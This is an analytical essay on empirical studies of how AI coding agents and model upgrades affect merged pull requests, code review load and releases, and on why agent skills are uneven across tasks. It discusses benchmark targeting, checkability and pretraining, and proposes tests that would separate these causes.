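In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, Hua found that 95% were merged by the person who opened them and 90% had no approval from another account. The median pull request merged in under half an hour. Although a merge usually suggests that someone else has accepted the change, most of these show only that the author considered the work done. A model that writes cleaner code might have done better with the maintainers in METR's blinded review, but it can't gain much where nobody else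 reviews the code. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if the differences between models appear mainly in other people's reviews.

Developers may also give harder work to a stronger model, which would lower its merge rate. Hua's design partly guards against this by comparing all of a developer's Claude-credited pull requests across periods, whichever model they name. But someone who put off a difficult job until Fable 5 returned would have kept a steady merge rate while getting less done. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and proposed new features about as often, though these are only rough signs of difficulty. During the Fable 5 study, pull requests naming that model changed about 16% more lines than the same developers' other work, but the interval ran from −9% to +48%.

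The Fable 5 users were also an unusual group, because they had to try the model within three days of its release to enter the study. That is hardly enough time to learn what a new model does well or to finish a large project with it. After access returned, Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until July 7. The period also included a US holiday and the release of Claude Sonnet 5.

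Much of the work also could not be identified in the records. Only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Claude Code name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who submitted anything during the suspension, only 84 credited Claude in a pull request. When Hua included every pull request from the same developers, the estimated effect of access was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But Fable 5 appeared in only 14% of that larger set during its first release and 2% after its return, so even a substantial effect would have been hard to detect.

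Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, SWE-bench Pro might accurately measure progress on harder problems and still be a poor guide to these developers' own work. Hua also suspects that the benchmark represents real work poorly. The merge rate would stay flat under either explanation, so the records can't distinguish between them. The records are good evidence that an upgrade doesn't raise the share of routine changes that developers accept, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't help people get more done.

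### What agents add to merged work

Introducing an agent has a clearer effect on the number of merged pull requests. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of two terminal-based agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimated how many pull requests early users would have merged without the tools, using data on colleagues who had tried neither. Between January 5 and April 29, 2026, the early users merged 24.0% more than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

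The gain lasted, at 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, with overlapping intervals. A false starting date in October 2025 gave −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, as it should have. Comparing each engineer's own weeks, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged about 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on at least five, than in weeks without it. Engineers may have used agents more in weeks with suitable tasks, so the researchers treat this result as an association.

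The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measured the additional effect of command-line agents. It found a larger gain for Copilot CLI than for Claude Code. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped the study.

Earlier use of AI tools made a larger difference in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a study of open-source projects. After projects began accepting pull requests from agents, commits rose by about 36% in those with no earlier sign of AI tools, but only 3% in those that had already used AI code editors. The second group contained just 117 projects, which were larger and busier to begin with, and the 3% estimate was imprecise.

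Better models may increase output in ways that Hua's one-week comparisons miss. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Claude Code's estimated effect on how many commits they made was stable while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the strongest models available, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to the better model, but they counted commits rather than accepted work, and the agent software may have improved at the same time.

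*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one company, found no such jump. AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after the three model releases it tested, which included Opus 4.5, but only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The company's records also didn't show who used which model, so the test would have missed any benefit that reached everybody at once.

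### From lines of code to released software

Demirer and colleagues also measured what happened between writing code and releasing software. They combined public activity by more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. Current non-users might have been using AI privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and after they adopted agents that work alongside them.

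| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding autonomous agents, which work without close supervision, brought the cumulative increase to 180% for commits, about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. A company that looked only at commits could wrongly expect nearly three times as much software.

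People often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate these effects. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was followed by a 23% increase. Even if busyness caused that entire increase, it would explain only part of the gain from agents. Agents write wordier code, which probably accounts for some of the rise in lines but can't directly inflate the number of releases.

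The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage multiplies its output by A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra material from that stage can replace human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Twice as much code then produces

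(0.75 × 2⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.43

times as much at the next stage, and about 1.25 times as much at the one after that. Even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the next stage's output by only 1.59, because people would still have to check and combine it.

Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. It uses the same two values at every stage and doesn't measure human effort directly. It also underpredicts the number of files, commits and pull requests that interactive agents produce, which would make sense if agents help with several stages instead of only the first. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of the later work.

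Releasing more software doesn't mean more people use it. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before coding agents spread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or users may be unable to find them among so many others, but the store records don't show which.

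Companies' records show a similar drop-off between code written and work finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests than expected from the trends at firms that adopted later or not at all.

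To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and larger projects made up of many issues. Both rose slightly, but the increases weren't statistically significant. The estimates for agents rule out a gain above 12%, but not a useful gain of 5% or 10%. The average issue didn't become longer, judging by a statistical prediction of how much time each would take an engineer, so it's less likely that teams were completing the same number of bigger tasks.

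### When reviewers can't keep up

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers had more code to read, and some of it apparently needed more attention.

The company that He and colleagues studied shows how such a bottleneck develops. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

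Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase after the announcement was gradual. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. After accounting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to individual AI use. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools, and more productive developers may have used them more.

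The records contain little sign that employees split their work into smaller pieces, though a public target also gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers couldn't measure how much the added code was worth to customers.

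The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received written comments from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

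The company's success measure, merged pull requests, didn't reflect any of this change. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of merged changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to modify. Agarwal and colleagues found that in open-source projects that accepted agents' work, automated warnings rose by about 18% and a measure of code complexity rose by 35% to 43%. They also found that complexity in some projects had begun to diverge before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

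### Telling a bottleneck from a weak agent

A shortage of reviewers can hide a real improvement in an agent. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 24. If an agent doubles the number written to 40, the team finishes only 24, which is 20% more than before, and the other 16 wait for review. If a better model raises the number written to 60, the team still finishes only 24, even if every change is correct and the benchmark ranked the two models accurately.

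The records can help distinguish this from a weakness in the agent's work. If changes wait a long time for a reviewer and then pass easily, the team lacks reviewing time. If reviewers reject or later reverse them, or ask for repeated revisions, the agent's code probably falls short in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. The two problems can make each other worse, because poor code takes longer to review and lengthens the wait for other changes.

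The evidence so far points to both explanations. Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision, which suggests that reviewers were dealing with weaker or less familiar code as well as more of it. He and colleagues found that pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and received about 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers. That looks more like a strain on reviewers' attention than a problem with the code. However, the company applied the labels itself and may have given AI safer tasks.

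A review bottleneck can't explain much of Hua's result, because the authors merged nearly all of their own work, usually within half an hour. Their output may have depended instead on how quickly they could think of worthwhile changes and describe them to an agent. A company that sees no increase in releases after an upgrade should therefore find out where the extra work is getting held up before it blames the model. If finished changes are already waiting for review, a higher-scoring agent will mostly increase the number waiting.

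## Judging whether benchmark choice explains uneven skills

Even when work doesn't have to wait for a reviewer, agents are good at some jobs and poor at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this jaggedness. One possible explanation, suggested by Sutskever, is that companies choose training tasks with release-day evaluations in mind. Other explanations call for different remedies. Publishing a test might be enough to get developers to work on a skill they neglect because no famous test covers it. But if they neglect the skill because nobody can check the work easily, a new test would mostly show that agents still lack it.

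### Four possible causes

The explanation closest to Sutskever's is that developers train toward headline benchmarks, the public tests whose scores they quote when they release a model. If this is right, a skill should improve faster once a test of it becomes famous, while similar skills without a famous test lag behind.

Developers may also build training environments for any work that customers will pay for, whether or not a benchmark exists. An agent's skills would then depend on the number and variety of its training environments. A company's private list of environments would predict its agent's strengths better than the benchmarks in its announcements, and the agent could be excellent at jobs on which no outsider has scored it.

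Skills may instead be uneven because some tasks are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can compute one far more easily for a bug fix than for a research plan. If this is the main cause, skills that are easy to check should improve first even at a company that ignores benchmarks.

The unevenness may also begin in pretraining. The public internet has a vast amount of Python code and long discussions of bugs and how people fixed them, but much less about how an engineering team decides which of two projects to abandon. If the data is responsible, a model that has only learned to predict text should already be better at coding than at making such decisions, and later training would add to that difference.

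Several of these causes probably operate at once, so the realistic aim is to find out how much each one contributes.

### Where the explanations disagree

The causes are hard to separate because they usually improve performance on the same tasks. If a program can check the result of a task, it is easy for researchers to turn the task into a benchmark and for developers to turn it into a training environment. Coding is the main example, and code is also plentiful in pretraining data.

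Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, half of them covered by headline benchmarks. A program can check 45 of the 50 benchmarked kinds but only 5 of the other 50. Suppose also that being checkable adds 30 points to an agent's score and that having a benchmark adds nothing. The benchmarked tasks would still score higher on average, by

(45/50 − 5/50) × 30 = 24 points.

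Someone who compared only the two averages would credit the benchmarks with an effect that came entirely from the checking. A fairer comparison holds one of the two properties fixed, which requires tasks of all four kinds:

| | A program can check the result | People have to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline benchmark | Fixing a bug from SWE-bench Pro | Making an architectural drawing for the Remote Labor Index |
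| No headline benchmark | Writing the code that runs OpenAI's models for their users | Designing a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers |

Nearly every explanation predicts fast progress on the bug fix and slow progress on the evaluation design, so those two cells are little help. The other two are more informative:

| Main cause | Code for running models | Architectural drawing |
|---|---|---|
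| Headline benchmarks | Slow progress | Fast progress once developers quote the score |
| Breadth of environments | Fast if developers have built many such environments | Fast if developers have built many such environments |
| Easy checking | Fast progress | Slow progress |
| Pretraining data | Depends on how much similar code is public | Depends on how many similar drawings are public |

The headline-benchmark and easy-checking explanations lead to opposite predictions in both columns. The explanation based on breadth of environments fits almost any result until someone counts the environments. To test the pretraining explanation, researchers would need to examine models before reinforcement learning.

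The categories in these tables are not sharply separated. Developers can have a language model grade a drawing, which makes the drawing partly checkable, although the automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index badly overrated some models. A benchmark can also be well known to researchers without appearing in any company's announcements.

### Tasks with an automatic check

Most of the evidence of rapid progress comes from tasks that a program can score. In their update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's chart of these horizons is one of the most closely watched measures in the field, so its software tasks belong in the same group as the SWE-bench bug fix. All four explanations predict rapid growth on tasks of this kind.

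The growth in METR's time horizons seems to be real. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. METR treats those times as exact, though some are averages of a few attempts and others are guesses for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

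Estimates of long time horizons are particularly uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its collection has few very long tasks and that the best models had solved nearly everything in it. The November update added longer tasks.

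Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relation was close to a straight line, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than those among recent ones.

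Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) comes closer to separating the causes. The researchers looked for a change of pace in four measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, and the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results in each series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results.

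Progress sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. They had also been trained with much more reinforcement learning, but developers had begun giving models more computing time per answer in the same few months, so either change could be the cause.

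WeirdML V2 was the exception, with scores that improved at a steady rate throughout. A program scores this benchmark too, by measuring how accurately a model's code classifies data, so if easy checking were enough to bring fast progress, WeirdML should have accelerated with the rest. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work, in which the model has five attempts and no outside tools. If so, a focus on headline benchmarks or the breadth of training environments would explain the uneven progress better than easy checking alone.

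The evidence is thin, though. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace. The ban on tools may also have removed one of the newer models' main advantages, in which case WeirdML would be an exception more because of its test conditions than because of training. And the measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers were trying to improve performance and a program can check the answers, so it is again hard to tell which of the two caused the acceleration.

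### Two jobs inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published estimated success rates for coding agents on work that has no public benchmark. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use the agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Between August 1 and October 18, agents working without human help completed an estimated 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

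Both jobs are technical and take place in one company, so a simple division between code and everything else can't explain the 54-point difference. Serving code looks more like the work in SWE-bench than monitoring does. It also seems easier to check, since a program can compare a model's outputs before and after a change and measure the speed. If either headline benchmarks or ease of checking explained the difference, we would expect better results on serving code, but OpenAI found better results on monitoring.

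Several things could explain the difference between the two rates. Serving code may be harder, because a small mistake can slow down or break a system that runs on thousands of chips. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate. If they hand over the routine part of monitoring and the difficult part of serving, the rates reflect people's habits as much as the agents' skills. Or OpenAI may have built more practice tasks for monitoring, which would fit the explanation based on environments, but outsiders can't check that. The comparison makes it harder to explain everything by whether a program can check the result, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

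OpenAI's other figures show how fast agents are improving at the company's own work. EconoTimes reports success rates for two ranges of task length, measured as the time a person would need. We can roughly estimate a time horizon from these rates if we treat the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and assume that ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, changes by a constant amount with each doubling of task length.

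| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |

The implied horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown about 3.8-fold. Two points per month are a weak basis for such a curve, and EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Still, the rates at least roughly doubled on tasks that nobody outside the company can practice on or cite in advertising. The improvement clearly extends beyond benchmark scores, although OpenAI could have used its own researchers' tasks for training.

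The difference in level is much larger than the difference in pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than 50%. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported from internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research tasks. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October.

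Part of the difference may come from how the two estimates count human time. METR's participants are new to a task, while an estimate for internal work may assume someone who already knows the project. If that person needs a third of the time, the same agent's internal horizon will be a third as long, even though the agent is equally capable. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolations from other benchmark scores rather than measurements. Familiarity with the project can't explain a factor of 33 by itself, unless insiders are far faster than most people would guess. The rest of the difference could come from the messiness of real work or from training toward tidy tasks, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell these apart.

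### Work that people have to judge

METR's update also covered work with no quick feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

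Every explanation predicts this weak performance on judgment tasks without a headline benchmark, so the change over time is more informative. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating could be consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, because a design might meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run.

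If the improvement is real, the agents either learned judgment from training on other work or trained on similar tasks graded by a person or a model. The training experiments on open models showed that habits such as checking the result can carry over widely, so the first explanation is plausible. But the trend is based on a few expert ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

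Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a stronger view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects on society. They worry that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers. In their own open-ended evaluation, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

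The rejections support the claim that there is a gap, but a single round of reviews can't show whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with better models, but they will still need a way to compare progress on benchmarks with progress on papers. If an agent's score on a coding benchmark rises from 40% to 80% while its papers go from hopeless to nearly publishable, there is no common unit for judging which improved more.

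The most surprising progress has been on work like the drawing, the table's example of judged work with a headline benchmark. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. If ease of checking determined progress, agents should have improved slowly on such work. Training toward headline benchmarks would explain the rise, but so would general improvement, broader training and better harnesses. Freelance projects also have parts that a program can check, such as whether a file opens or a video has the right length, and an agent could gain a good deal from learning to get those right.

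### Pretraining and private code

The figures so far come from finished agents, after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also measured its base models, before that stage. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of

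−log(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

A lower value means the model predicts the code better. From 2022 to early 2026, the value fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token used to grow by 2% a year and now grows by 17%.

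A base model hasn't been trained in reinforcement learning environments, and no hidden test grades it on this sample. At least some of the recent progress in code therefore seems to come from pretraining, which can improve through better data, a larger model or a better training method. This weakens the case for attributing all programming gains to reinforcement learning on benchmark-style tasks.

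The measurement is weaker evidence about uneven skills. To show that pretraining favors code, OpenAI would need to track the same models on other kinds of private text, such as contracts or medical notes, and find slower progress there. Predicting code well also doesn't mean a model can finish a job, as the large gains from practice on SWE-smith showed. Developers may also mix benchmark-style exercises into pretraining, as they did with multiple-choice questions, so even a base model's strengths could partly reflect the choice of benchmarks.

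### Why scores rise together

A model that beats another at coding usually beats it at mathematics and general knowledge as well. That is awkward for any theory in which each skill depends on its own special training. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and such a scale would be of little use if the benchmarks ranked models in unrelated orders. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI used a formula of the kind that designers of school examinations use:

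P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each model gets one value of θ for all the questions. If the formula fits well, this one number accounts for most of the differences between the models, and researchers say the scores have a strong common factor.

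A model can look very uneven even if the formula gives it only one ability. If a is 1 for both of OpenAI's jobs, the success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code correspond to a difference of 2.4 in difficulty. If the agents' ability rose by 2.4, they would succeed at serving code 79% of the time and at monitoring 98% of the time, which would close most of the gap. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding in a few years. If that pattern holds, some of today's weak spots are tasks that models will do well once their ability rises enough. Benchmark choice would not be needed to explain those weak spots, though we would still need to explain why a task that people find easy has a high b for AI.

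A common factor doesn't have to be general intelligence, however. Among children aged 4 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both grow with age. Models from different years could have the same kind of link between their scores if developers prepared each generation more thoroughly for all the famous tests. Write model i's score on benchmark j as

xᵢⱼ = gᵢ + tᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where g is general ability, t is the benefit of preparing for benchmarks as a group, and e is everything specific to one model on one benchmark. If every e has the same variance and is independent of the rest, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

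Var(g + t) / (Var(g + t) + Var(e)).

Only the sum g + t appears in it. If that sum has a variance of 9 and e has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.9, whether the models differ entirely in ability or entirely in preparation. A task that nobody prepares for would tell the two cases apart:

| Model | Coding benchmark | Mathematics benchmark | Unlisted task, if ability improved | Unlisted task, if only preparation improved |
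|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 30% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Newest | 70% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

In this example, the coding and mathematics scores are perfectly correlated, and they are the same in both cases. A strong common factor is evidence against one version of the benchmark explanation, in which each company trains for a few tests of its own choosing, because that would weaken the correlation between scores. It isn't evidence against the version Lambert describes, in which laboratories work on about 50 evaluations at once.

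The part of a score that the common factor doesn't explain is a better place to look for selective training. Guo and colleagues found gaps of this kind between predicted and actual scores on banking tasks, but the predictions were weak, and selective training is only one possible cause.

When the experiments gave many models the same practice, the models' rankings agreed much better across benchmarks. Unequal preparation had made a common factor harder to see. Preparation therefore can't explain all the agreement between benchmarks, at least for the open models and mostly short questions in those experiments. For commercial agents on long tasks, the relative contributions of ability and preparation are still unknown.

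### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct evidence would be developers' records of how many training environments they built for each kind of work, when they built them, and which benchmarks they were tracking at the time. Researchers could then test whether agents are better at kinds of work with more environments, and whether a famous benchmark still makes a difference between kinds of work with the same number of environments.

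Companies have commercial reasons to withhold this information. Anthropic let METR, an invited evaluator, see confidential material for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. It allowed METR to list what was missing. An outside evaluator might similarly review training data and publish only rough counts for each cell of the table, but a rival could learn something even from those.

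Secret tests require less from developers. To help answer this question, they should cover jobs with no headline benchmark, and both work that a program can check and work that experts judge. The testers would also have to keep the results out of product announcements, because developers soon target a secret test once its scores are famous. Epoch AI's trial of agents on its own employees' tasks and METR's evaluation-design task already resemble this. A larger set would need enough tasks of each kind, and records of how long people take on all of them, so that researchers could compare jobs that people find equally hard.

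Researchers could also follow scores from before a benchmark became popular to well afterward, alongside a secret test of the same skill. Suppose that scores on the famous test rise from 40% to 75% while scores on the secret one rise from 38% to 60%. The extra gain is

(75 − 40) − (60 − 38) = 13 points.

If scores on a headline benchmark start rising faster than scores on a similar, unquoted test only after developers begin quoting the benchmark, that would be good evidence of the benchmark's influence. If both scores rise equally, either the skill is improving for some other reason, or training for the benchmark carries over so well to the other test that the difference between these explanations hardly matters to a buyer.

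Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did something close to this when they compared question-answering models from before and after practice on test-style questions became common. Their rewritten tests served as the less familiar comparison, because newer models outperformed older ones on them only in the famous test's format. Their study is the best evidence for separating the four causes, and it supports the influence of benchmarks, but it covers only short questions and models that are now old.

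Researchers could try this with agents on SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark in February 2026 gave developers a stronger reason to aim for it. Scale AI could run models from before and after that month on the benchmark's 731 public tasks and 858 secret ones, then check whether scores rose more on the public tasks. With success rates near 70% and independent results, the standard error of the difference between the two gains would be about 3.3 percentage points, so one pair of models would reveal a difference of 7 points but probably not one of 3. Combining results from several developers' models would make smaller differences detectable.

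Since the secret tasks share the public ones' format, such a gap would suggest that answers had leaked or that developers had chosen model versions that happened to suit the public tasks. It would not reveal the effect of practice with the format, which helps on both sets. To measure that effect, Scale AI would need a third set that tests the same repairs in another form, such as the short, careless requests programmers type at work.
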